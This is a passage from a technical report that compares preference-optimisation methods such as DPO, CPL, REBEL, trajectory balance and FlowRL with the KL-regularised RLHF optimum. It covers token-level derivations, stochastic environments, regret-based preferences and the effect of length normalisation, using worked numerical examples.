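| Exponential loss | π_ref·exp(r/(2β)) | Yes, after rescaling | Half of RLHF's β |
| IPO | π_ref·exp(win rate against μ/τ) | No, in general | Close when reward gaps are small and τ = β/4 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC with π_ref) | Depends on which response people prefer, not how strongly | No, in general | Equal only if the margin happens to match the reward gaps |
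| KTO | With equal weights, zero for any response labelled undesirable more than half the time | No | None in general |
| f-DPO | π_ref·(f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β) | For one penalty only | The penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| DPO without π_ref | exp(r/β) | No, in general | Equal if π_ref is uniform |
| SimPO | exp(\|y\|·(r + c)/β) when γ = 0; otherwise a compromise between pairs | No, in general | Equal if γ = 0, all lengths match, π_ref is uniform and RLHF's penalty is β/\|y\| |
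| ORPO | A compromise between copying the winners and matching reward gaps in log-odds | No | None in general |
| Online DPO | π_ref·exp(r/β) is a stopping point | Yes | Same β and π_ref as RLHF |
| Online IPO and self-play | π_ref·exp(win rate against π/τ) | No, in general | Close when reward gaps are small and τ = β/4 |

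## Does the equivalence survive when a response is a sequence of decisions?

So far, this report has treated a response as a single choice from a list, such as A, B or C. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPO treats each token as a separate choice, while the original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one choice. For a single answer to a prompt, this difference doesn't affect the optimum. It can matter for an agent that talks to users or calls tools, because the agent doesn't control their replies or outputs.

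### Text generation as a series of choices

The standard model of sequential choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In text generation, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the previous state with that token appended. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response, while the KL penalty builds up token by token.

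The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens. The KL divergence between two policies' responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The RLHF objective therefore has the same value whether we compute it over tokens or whole responses, and an unrestricted token-by-token policy can reach the same optimum.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what this optimum looks like at each token. They start from the end of the response and work backwards. Let q(s, a) be the value of choosing token a in state s. If a ends the response, q(s, a) is the reward r(x, y). Otherwise, it is the value V(s′) of the new state s′, where

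V(s) = β·log Σ π_ref(a|s)·exp(q(s, a)/β).

This recursion, in the form that Shi and colleagues give it, carries the final reward back to the prompt. V is called a soft value because it lies between the average of q under π_ref, which it approaches when β is large, and the maximum, which it approaches when β is small. At the prompt, V equals β·log Z(x). The optimal policy at each token is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp( [q(s, a) − V(s)]/β ),

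so β·log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = q(s, a) − V(s). The log-ratio at each token is thus a soft advantage: it measures how much better that token is than the soft value of the state.

In the running example, suppose A is "Try later", B is "Wait" and C is "Try restarting", and each word is one token. As before, the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1.

| Choice | Probability under π_ref | q | Soft advantage | Probability under RLHF optimum |
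|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try" as the first token | 0.700 | 1.039 | 0.011 | 0.708 |
| "Wait" as the first token | 0.300 | 1 | −0.027 | 0.292 |
| "later" after "Try" | 0.714 | 0 | −1.039 | 0.253 |
| "restarting" after "Try" | 0.286 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.747 |

Multiplying 0.708 by 0.747 gives C its usual probability of 0.529. Under π_ref, responses that begin with "Try" average a reward of 0.57, less than the reward of 1 for "Wait". The optimum still makes "Try" slightly more likely, because the trained policy usually follows it with "restarting".

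If we add the soft advantages along a response, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is r(x, y) − V(x). When we compare two responses to the same prompt, V(x) cancels, as β·log Z(x) did earlier, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

### Which token earned the reward?

Rafailov and colleagues also let each token have its own reward, and prove that DPO can still represent any preferences that such rewards produce. But we can't tell from comparisons between whole responses how the reward was divided among the tokens. In the example, we could give "Try" a reward of 1 and subtract 1 from whatever follows it. The totals would stay at 0 for A and 2 for C, so people's choices and the optimal policy wouldn't change. The soft advantages are one way to divide the total, and people may not have had it in mind.

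Token log-ratios can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues examined them in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained by DPO to summarise forum posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. Rafailov and colleagues show only a few such examples and call the evidence qualitative.

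The derivation also implies that, at the optimum, searching for the continuation with the highest combined reward, reference log-probability and future value is the same as searching for the most probable one. The same model's win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10–15% when it kept five candidate continuations at each step instead of one. With more candidates, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

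### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

A reward model only has to score finished text, but a policy has to choose "Try" before the rest of the response exists, so it must account for everything that might follow. The value of "Try" therefore depends on π_ref as well as on the rewards. If π_ref gave equal probability to "later" and "restarting", that value would rise from 1.04 to 1.43 with the same rewards. In a long response, the value of an early token is an average over a very large number of possible endings.

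Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why developers sometimes get acceptable results from a small reward model but can't use a policy that is too small. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2025 paper on this token-level view, adds that the optimal policy is hard to learn in practice because each label only records which complete response won.

The extra complexity can also affect how much data each method needs. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities depend on d_P features. With n comparisons, the error in RLHF's solution is of order √(d_R/n), and DPO's is of order √(d_P/n) with the best choice of β. If we ignore the other factors in these bounds, DPO needs about d_P/d_R times as many comparisons for the same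 error. Nika and colleagues expect d_P to be larger in sequential tasks, because the policy has to represent future values even when the reward is simple.

### When the environment adds luck

The cancellation that leads to the DPO loss requires each action to have exactly one possible result. That is true of appending a token. In a random environment, the agent can't know which state will come next, so the log-ratio at the optimum depends on an average:

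β·log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = (average of reward + V(s′)) − V(s).

Adding these up over a trajectory no longer gives the reward that the agent actually received. Instead,

total reward = V(start) + sum of β·log(π*/π_ref) + luck,

where luck is the sum, over all steps, of the difference between what happened and what the agent could expect on average after its action. Rafailov and colleagues note that their proof of a one-to-one match between reward functions and q-functions doesn't hold in general MDPs. In an episode of limited length with known transition probabilities, though, that match survives randomness, because we can recover the average reward for each action by subtracting the average next value. It is the cancellation that fails.

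The smallest example has one decision. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and β = 1. Both actions have an expected reward of 1, so the RLHF optimum stays at 50:50.

Now suppose that we apply the usual formula to whole trajectories and multiply the probability of each by exp(reward):

- safe: 0.5·e¹ ≈ 1.359
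- risky, pays 0: 0.25·e⁰ = 0.25
- risky, pays 2: 0.25·e² ≈ 1.847

After rescaling, the risky action has a probability of about 61%. The same calculation makes the risky action pay off 88% of the time, which no policy can bring about, because the agent chooses the action and the environment chooses the payoff. An agent that takes the risky action 61% of the time gets no extra reward and incurs a KL penalty, so its RLHF score is 0.977 instead of 1. (Losses that match trajectory probabilities to rewards, the subject of the next section, have to deal with the same problem.)

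DPO doesn't necessarily make this mistake, because its loss can be limited to the probabilities of the agent's own actions. But a policy's log-ratio for the risky action is the same whether the gamble then pays 0 or 2, so no policy can give the trajectory that pays 2 a higher implicit reward than the one that pays 0. If people judge trajectories by their total reward, DPO can only fit how often they prefer the risky action's outcome on average. In this example, people prefer a payoff of 2 to the safe 1 in 73.1% of comparisons and a payoff of 0 in 26.9%. The average is 50%, so DPO happens to give the right answer.

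Gambles with less symmetrical payoffs show the disagreement. In each of the three below, the risky and safe actions both have an expected reward of 1. The table gives the probability of choosing the risky action when β = 1.

| Payoff of the risky action | RLHF | DPO, people judge total reward | Trajectories reweighted by exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 61% |
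| 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 50% | 34% | 99.9% |
| −8 with probability 0.1, otherwise 2 | 50% | 66% | 71% |

DPO avoids the action with a rare large gain and favours the one with a rare large loss. Choice probabilities level off as the reward gap grows, so a win by 9 raises them little more than a win by 3. At β = 0.1, DPO would choose the second gamble only 0.14% of the time, while RLHF would still choose it 50% of the time. The error is smaller when the payoffs are smaller. If the safe reward and all payoffs in the second gamble are divided by ten, DPO chooses that gamble 49.9% of the time at β = 1.

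RLHF gets these cases right if its reward model is given the outcome of the gamble. The reward model then learns the rewards of 0, 1 and 10 up to a constant, and the reinforcement learning stage averages them over the outcomes that actually occur. A reward model given only the action would have to average people's choices, as DPO does.

DPO and RLHF therefore reach different solutions here, even though people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and the policy can be any distribution over actions. For sequential tasks, equivalence also requires that each action have only one possible result or that people's judgements not depend on luck.

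### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Whether judgements depend on luck is a question about people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two answers. Under the usual model, people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the one with the better decisions. Its regret is

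sum over steps of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ],

where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and V*(s) is the highest Q* available in that state. Both models turn the difference between two trajectories into a choice probability with the same logistic function.

Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Someone who judges by total reward prefers the winning ticket to not playing, while someone who judges by regret doesn't. In each gamble in the table, both actions are equally good decisions, so the regret model predicts indifference even between payoffs of 10 and 0.

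The models can also disagree without randomness if people see only part of a trajectory. Knox and colleagues describe a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips of two steps each have a total reward of −2, but in the first the agent heads for the goal and in the second it wastes its moves. The total-reward model predicts that people will be indifferent between the clips, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first.

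When deterministic trajectories start from the same state and run to the end, regret equals a constant minus total reward, so the models coincide. Two finished answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the distinction doesn't matter in ordinary DPO. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly presents its token-level Bradley–Terry model as equivalent to the regret model.

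Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences over all possible pairs contain enough information to identify the optimal policies, while total-reward preferences sometimes don't. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays either −10 or some positive amount w with equal chance. If people always choose the higher payoff, they rank the outcomes the same way for w = 9 and w = 11, though the risky action is worth taking only when w = 11. If their choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, the choice frequencies would reveal the size of w.

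A second failure can occur even when people are consistent. If the compared clips all have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for each step leaves every total-reward comparison unchanged. But changing the grid's reward from −1 to +1 per step would make the best policy avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between complete responses of different lengths don't have this problem, because the added constant changes their totals by different amounts.

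Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by collecting judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk on a delivery task in a grid world. The regret model predicted people's choices more accurately and led to policies that better suited their preferences. The task was deterministic, so it didn't test how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

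### Learning a policy from regret

If people do judge by regret, a DPO-like loss can work in a random environment. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α. At its optimum, the soft advantage of an action is exactly α·log π*(a|s). Contrastive preference learning (CPL) puts this into the regret model and minimises the average of

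−log σ( sum over preferred segment of γ^t·α·log π(a|s) − sum over rejected segment of γ^t·α·log π(a|s) ).

A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives less weight to later steps. The soft advantage averages over the possible results of an action, so it doesn't depend on which result happened to occur. No terms have to cancel between steps, so the two segments can start in different states.

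Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the person's reward function if:

- people choose according to the regret model, with noise,
- there is an unlimited number of comparisons, and
- the policy class can represent the solution.

The developer must also know the person's discount factor, which the paper lists as a limitation. To get the RLHF optimum rather than the entropy-regularised one, we replace log π with log(π/π_ref) and α with β. With complete trajectories and γ = 1, the result is the DPO loss restricted to the agent's own actions. The same loss can therefore lead to the RLHF optimum if people judge decisions, but to a different solution if they judge outcomes. In the second gamble, people who judged by regret would be indifferent, and the solution would be 50:50 instead of 34:66.

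The theorem also assumes that regret is measured relative to the optimum of the penalised objective, which depends on π_ref and β. Both cancel for complete, deterministic trajectories. For partial segments, or tasks with several steps and random transitions, the theorem requires people to judge each decision by what a policy tied to π_ref would do next. People have no reason to do that, though the difference may be small when the penalty is weak.

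With limited data, CPL has the same coverage problem as DPO. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a factor λ below 1, which favours policies that stay close to the data. The factor also changes the population optimum, so the theorem for the original loss no longer applies.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" (2023) tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot tasks, using segments of 64 steps. The main comparison was with P-IQL, which learns a reward function and then uses reinforcement learning on the fixed dataset. When the policy received the robot's state directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. On image inputs, CPL trained about 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. But the labels came from estimated regret, so CPL might not have the same advantage with labels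 from people.

CPL had mixed results on four datasets with real human preferences. It scored 109.1 to P-IQL's 88.6 on one task with a simulated hopping robot, but 48.3 to P-IQL's 71.6 on one with a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking-robot labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. Later work builds on CPL, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

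### Conversations and tools

A language model that calls a calculator is in a deterministic environment if the same input always gives the same output. A user or a search engine can make the environment random, because their replies to the same input can vary. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) gives the search engine as an example of a random transition, because the next state includes text that the model didn't write. It also proves that in some random environments, any plan fixed in advance scores at least 0.5 lower than the best policy that reacts to what happens.

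The simplest way to use DPO on such trajectories is to treat the whole conversation as one response. If the developer includes the user's messages or tool outputs in the loss, the model can fit a lucky trajectory by predicting luckier replies. In the first gamble, if the reference model predicts the payoffs accurately, DPO would then learn exactly the reweighted distribution above and choose the risky action 61% of the time. In the second, it would choose the risky action 99.9% of the time. Leaving those messages and outputs out of the loss avoids this error, but the policy still can't account for luck, which is why DPO arrives at 34%.

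Several 2024 methods for longer interactions change different parts of the problem. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* replaces the usual KL penalty with one on how often the policy visits each state-action pair. It also adjusts for trajectory length. Because an early decision affects all later states, the new penalty counts it repeatedly, and the loss gives more weight to early steps. Its optimum therefore generally differs from that of RLHF, even in a deterministic environment. In the one-step gambles, the loss is the same as DPO's, so it doesn't remove the effect of luck.

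Nika and colleagues use a similar penalty to extend DPO to MDPs. Their derivation relies on deterministic transitions, and they leave open whether DPO can be extended to more general settings.

REFUEL, from *Regressing the Relative Future*, deals with luck more directly. It takes a conversation up to some turn, samples two possible replies from the current policy and continues each version to the end. It then uses least squares to fit the difference in the replies' log-ratios to the difference in final reward. A least-squares fit predicts the average difference, so good and bad luck cancel out given enough samples. In all three gambles, that average is zero, so a uniform policy stays at 50:50. The method needs numerical rewards and a way to restart a conversation from the same point, such as a simulated user. Its log-ratios are relative to the previous round's policy instead of a fixed π_ref,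 so repeated rounds don't lead to the RLHF optimum unless the reward includes the usual KL penalty.

Shani and colleagues, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare complete conversations and look for a Nash policy instead of fitting a reward. That changes the target even when outcomes don't depend on chance, as an earlier section explained. When they do, the Nash policy still depends on how often an action wins, not on how much it wins by. In the second gamble, the risky action beats the safe one 34% of the time, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy would never choose it.

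Another approach is to learn how the environment behaves. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) motivates this with conversations in which users are satisfied only after several exchanges. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from a fixed set of comparisons and keeps one probability distribution over reward functions and another over transition rules. In each round, it samples two combinations of reward and rules, computes the best policy for each and runs both policies, and a person then chooses the better trajectory. Because PSPL plans with an explicit model of the transitions, it can average over random transitions even though people judge trajectories by total reward.

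Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The bound covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, which are much simpler than open-ended conversation, and they use an approximate version of PSPL for larger problems. In two benchmark environments, PSPL did better than DPO and IPO trained on fixed data. It also collected new comparisons during training, so the advantage can't be attributed to its handling of luck alone. PSPL's objective has no KL penalty, so with enough data it should approach the policy with the highest expected reward, which in general is not the RLHF optimum.

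## Do methods that match trajectory probabilities to rewards reach the RLHF optimum?

DPO and related methods learn from choices between responses. In many tasks, a developer already has a score for each complete response, from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. The formula for the RLHF optimum then gives the probability that each response should have, up to the constant Z. Several methods fit the policy to those probabilities by regression instead of using the usual policy-gradient algorithms. In their basic form, these methods have the same optimum as RLHF, but some changes that developers make for long responses alter that optimum.

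### RLHF as distribution matching

The RLHF objective can be written as J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), where π* = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, so maximising it is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue from this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that RLHF is fundamentally an inference problem.

They treat π_ref as a prior and exp(r/β) as the probability that a response passes some test. To keep this probability from exceeding 1, we first subtract a constant from all the rewards so that none is positive. The responses that pass are distributed according to the RLHF optimum. In the running example, π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards of A, B and C are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. If we subtract 2 from each reward, A passes 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% and C always. Sampling from π_ref and discarding the failures keeps 37.8%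 of the samples, in the RLHF-optimal proportions (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). This requires no training, but with a language model it could discard far too many responses to be practical.

The logarithm of the pass rate, −0.973, is also the highest RLHF score any policy can get with the lowered rewards. The reference policy scores −1.3, which is lower by 0.327, its KL divergence from the optimum. Statisticians call this way of approximating a distribution variational inference.

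Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to approximate it. A method can therefore aim for the same target distribution as RLHF without using reinforcement learning.

### Trajectory balance

One such method comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects such as molecules step by step, with probability proportional to a positive score. The score must be π_ref·exp(r/β) for the target to be the RLHF optimum. Sampling in proportion to r itself would give (0, 1/3, 2/3) in the running example, although papers often describe GFlowNets as sampling "in proportion to reward".

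The trajectory-balance loss for a response, as Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) use it in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, is

( log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x) )².

The quantity inside the brackets, the residual, equals log(π/π*). With log Z ≈ 1.027, it is zero for all three responses at the RLHF optimum:

| Response | r/β | log(π*/π_ref) | Residual at the RLHF optimum | Residual at π_ref |
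|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.027 | 0 | 1.027 |
| B | 1 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.027 |
| C | 2 | 0.973 | 0 | −0.973 |

Conversely, if the loss is zero on every response, the policy is the RLHF optimum. If the loss uses some number C in place of Z, zero loss means that π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/C for every y. These probabilities must sum to one, so C must equal Z, and π is π*. A developer can therefore train an estimate of Z alongside the policy, and the estimate will be correct if the loss reaches zero on every response.

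The proof has three requirements:

- The sampling distribution gives every response some probability. If training samples only A and B and also learns Z, the probability of C is unconstrained, as it is under DPO. A known Z helps here, because it fixes A at 0.179 and B at 0.292, which leaves 0.529 for C. With several unsampled responses, it would fix only their total.
- The policy class contains π*.
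- Z is correct or free to be learned. If we sample the three responses equally often and wrongly fix log Z at 0, no policy has zero loss, and the best one is about (0.25, 0.32, 0.43).

Path consistency is a similar condition that applies to any stretch of a response. The token-level formulas in the previous section imply that the sum of β·log(π*/π_ref) over a stretch of tokens equals the soft value at its end minus the soft value at its start. If the response finishes there, the final reward replaces the end value. Trajectory balance is this condition applied to the whole response, because the soft value at the prompt is β·log Z. Using shorter stretches locates the policy's errors more precisely, but the developer must estimate a soft value at each intermediate point.

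*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) compares whole-response and partial-response losses on Llama-3.2-1B. One of its tasks has few enough solutions to list in full, so the paper can measure the divergence between the model's distribution and the exact solutions. This measurement is useful because accuracy scores alone can't show whether a policy matches its target.

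### The gradient on fresh samples

Suppose the responses come from the current policy, and we differentiate the loss while treating the samples as fixed. The expected gradient of half the loss is

average of (residual·∇log π) = ∇KL(π ‖ π*) = −(1/β)·∇J(π).

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, take this known property as their starting point. It means that trajectory balance on fresh samples moves the policy in the same expected direction as the KL-regularised policy gradient. With exact gradients and small steps, the two methods follow the same path, and they have the same stopping points even if the policy class is too small to contain π*. (In a random environment the loss can't reach zero, but this gradient is still correct if the log-ratios include only the agent's own actions.)

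Errors in Z don't affect the expected gradient either. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, and any constant added to a prompt's residuals cancels. For example, at π_ref in the running example, the expected gradient step lowers A's logit by 0.35 times the step size and raises B's by 0.09 times and C's by 0.26 times the step size, whether log Z is set to 1.027 or 0. A bad estimate of Z only makes individual updates noisier. This cancellation fails on old samples, which is why the wrong Z above led to the wrong policy.

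### Comparing responses to remove Z

Bartoldson and colleagues don't train a network to predict Z. They sample K responses to the same prompt and estimate log Z as the average of

r(y)/β − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

On fresh samples, the expected value of this estimate is J(π)/β. In the running example, it rises from 0.7 to 1.027 as the policy approaches the optimum, where the estimate is exactly log Z for every response.

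With this estimate in the loss, the average loss becomes the variance of the K values. A variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of values, so the method in effect compares pairs of responses and penalises

( log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂ − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β )².

Up to a constant factor, this is the reward-distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues, discussed earlier, applied to sampled pairs. Z cancels for the same reason as in DPO, and the minimiser over all policies is again the RLHF optimum.

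Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build a reinforcement learning algorithm from this regression. In round t, the current policy π_t supplies one response, and either π_t or a fixed dataset supplies the other. The next policy minimises the squared error

( (1/η)·[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²,

where η sets the step size. As in REFUEL, the previous policy π_t has replaced π_ref, which changes the result of repeated training. An exact fit gives π_{t+1} proportional to π_t·exp(η·r), so after T rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(T·η·r) if training started at π_ref. Each round therefore ends at an RLHF optimum, but for a smaller and smaller β. With η = 0.5, the running example reaches the optimum for β = 1 after two rounds, while after ten it answers C 99% of the time.

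A developer can make the sequence converge to a fixed RLHF optimum by subtracting β·log(π_t/π_ref) from the reward in each round. If the fits are exact, each round then multiplies every error in the differences between log-ratios by 1 − ηβ, which is one half in this example.

Gao and colleagues prove that REBEL can compete with any policy that the collected data cover, if it solves each regression well. In their 2024 experiments, it did better than PPO and DPO at summarising forum posts with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. According to Fawkes and Hartford, the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a related loss, with the sampling policy as the reference and the average reward to estimate β·log Z.

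### Training on old samples

The optimum of trajectory balance doesn't depend on which policy generated the responses, as long as every possible response can be generated. Bartoldson and colleagues use this to keep training hardware from sitting idle while the model writes new responses, a common delay in reinforcement learning. In trajectory balance with asynchrony (TBA), several "searcher" machines generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the policy and store them in a shared buffer. Meanwhile, one "trainer" machine updates the policy on samples from the buffer, favouring either recent responses or ones with high rewards.

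The first test of TBA used school-level maths problems and a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs, in 82 minutes on four GPUs. TBA reportedly had 1.8% higher accuracy than an asynchronous version of DPO and ran 1.5 times as fast.

TBA gave almost the same results as standard methods on summarising forum posts with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The table includes RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. Perplexity is an approximate measure of distance from π_ref.

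| Method | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| TBA | 1.13 | 86% |
| PPO | 1.14 | 86% |
| Online DPO | 1.13 | 85% |
| RLOO | 1.13 | 82% |

Such a table might well come from methods that share an optimum or from methods that stop at different policies of similar quality. The target policy also changed during the TBA runs, because Bartoldson and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.05 over the first eighth of training. They took the baseline results from another paper.

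The age of the samples mattered more than the theory of the optimum suggests. The win rate was 67% when 40% of the draws came from the most recent responses, 82% when half did and 80% when 60% did. These settings have the same population optimum if the policy can represent it, so the differences must come from limits in the model, data or training time.

### FlowRL and its changed target

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply trajectory balance to long solutions in maths and coding. They train a small three-layer network to predict log Z from the prompt. They describe FlowRL as matching the full distribution of rewards, unlike methods that maximise reward, such as PPO and its relative GRPO, which the next section covers.

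Zhu and colleagues first write the target as exp(15·r)/Z, without π_ref. This target would be useless for a language model, because nearly all the probability would go to nonsense. One extra unit of reward makes a string about 3.3 million times as likely, but nonsense strings outnumber correct solutions by far more than that. They add π_ref before deriving the training loss. If they had made no other changes, FlowRL would have the same optimum as RLHF with β = 1/15.

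The loss also divides log π and log π_ref by the number of tokens in the response, |y|, to prevent very large gradients. It doesn't divide the reward or log Z. Zero loss then implies

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( |y|·(r(y)/β − c) ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If all responses have the same length, this is the RLHF optimum with a penalty of β/|y|. For solutions of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is a thousand times weaker than the formula without length normalisation would suggest.

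If response lengths differ, the target isn't an RLHF optimum for this reward at any β. For example, suppose β = 1 and three responses are equally likely under π_ref. One is wrong, with 10 tokens and a reward of 0. The other two are correct, with 10 and 20 tokens, and each has a reward of 1.

| Response | RLHF optimum | Target with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 10 tokens | 15.5% | 0.002% |
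| Correct, 10 tokens | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Correct, 20 tokens | 42.2% | 56.6% |

The wrong answer almost disappears, and the longer correct answer becomes more likely than the shorter one, although they have the same reward.

Reward scaling changes the target again. FlowRL samples eight solutions to each problem, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the target, because the mean is constant for the prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the strength of the KL penalty depend on how often the current policy succeeds. If rewards are 0 or 1 and four of the eight solutions are correct, the scaled rewards of correct and wrong solutions differ by 2. If only one solution is correct or only one is wrong, they differ by about 3.

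Together, these changes bring FlowRL's target very close to reward maximisation. With solutions of 1,000 tokens and a scaled gap of 2, the target multiplies the odds of a correct solution over a wrong one by e^30,000. It preserves only π_ref's mixture of correct solutions, provided they have the same length. This may help diversity, since pure reward maximisation does not favour a varied set of correct solutions over a single one. But RLHF with a very small β preserves the same mixture, and the GRPO objective that Zhu and colleagues print also includes a KL penalty. The contrast with reward maximisation therefore depends largely on how strong each method's penalty is.

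FlowRL did better on average in the paper's experiments. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that FlowRL outperformed GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1%, which are percentage-point differences for the larger model. With the smaller model, FlowRL's lead was between three and four points, and GRPO beat it by ten points on one of the six benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the solutions' diversity, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most diverse baseline. None of these measurements shows how close any of the policies came to its target.

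### Replacing the learned Z

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL's learned estimate of Z was almost useless. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% accuracy on maths with the learned estimate and 36.2% when they replaced it with random draws from a normal distribution. They conclude that a few hundred updates are too few for the network to learn Z. That may be right, but even a perfect estimate would make little difference to the average update on fresh samples, because errors in Z cancel. With length normalisation, they cancel exactly only if all responses have the same length. Otherwise, an estimate of log Z that is too high pushes the policy towards longer responses.

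The learned estimate seemed to make training unstable. In a FlowRL training log that Liu and colleagues examined, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. In a synthetic test with a known three-peaked target, FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform after 500 steps.

Their own method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z from the batch, as TBA does, and limits the influence of responses with very large residuals. It scored 40.9% on the same maths test. Without the limit, it scored 37.0%, less than a point above the version with random noise, so most of the improvement seems to come from the limit rather than the better estimate of Z. The figures for FlowRL, PPO and GRPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so differences between the two training setups could also contribute to the improvement.

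Liu and colleagues also report that directly minimising the variance of the estimates of log Z barely improved on the starting model. This is surprising, because the variance loss and trajectory balance with a batch estimate have the same gradient if the samples are fresh and the loss includes no length normalisation or limit on residuals. Stale samples, length normalisation, a limit on residuals, or some combination of these must therefore explain the difference in results.

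GFlowRL also trained stably on larger models where FlowRL failed to converge. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, it averaged 83.4% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 82.4% for GRPO and 81.3% for the starting model.

Liu and colleagues prove that a policy with zero loss is the RLHF optimum, but their proof applies only without the length normalisation that GFlowRL uses. They call the effect of normalisation mild and say that it vanishes when responses have similar lengths. In that case, normalisation no longer favours longer correct responses, but it still divides the original penalty by the length.

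### Matching in the other direction

A policy can also approach π* by minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π). Korbak and colleagues cite generative distributional control (GDC), a 2021 method that does this and gets results comparable to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The forward KL is an average over responses from π*, which a developer can't sample directly, so they have to draw responses from another policy and reweight them.

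Forward and reverse matching share an optimum if the policy class contains π*, but can differ if it doesn't. In the earlier example with rewards (1, 1, 0) and β = 0.1, the policy's single parameter θ can raise the probability of one good response only by lowering that of the other. RLHF concentrates on one of them, while forward matching, like DPO, stays at the reference policy, θ = 0.

Trajectory balance can reach either solution, depending on the samples it is trained on. With fresh samples, it follows the RLHF gradient and moves away from θ = 0 after any small disturbance. With a fixed dataset containing equal numbers of all three responses and a batch estimate of Z, its best policy has θ = 0, the same as forward matching.

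Fawkes and Hartford describe the squared loss as mode-seeking, meaning that it tends to concentrate the policy on a few peaks of the target, because its gradient on fresh samples is that of the reverse KL. This complicates Zhu and colleagues' claim that FlowRL encourages the policy to cover all the peaks. Neither tendency matters at the exact optimum, where the policy equals the target.

Fawkes and Hartford show how to get the gradient of other divergences by changing the function applied to the residual d. For the forward KL, half the squared loss, d²/2, becomes

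e^(−d) + d − 1.

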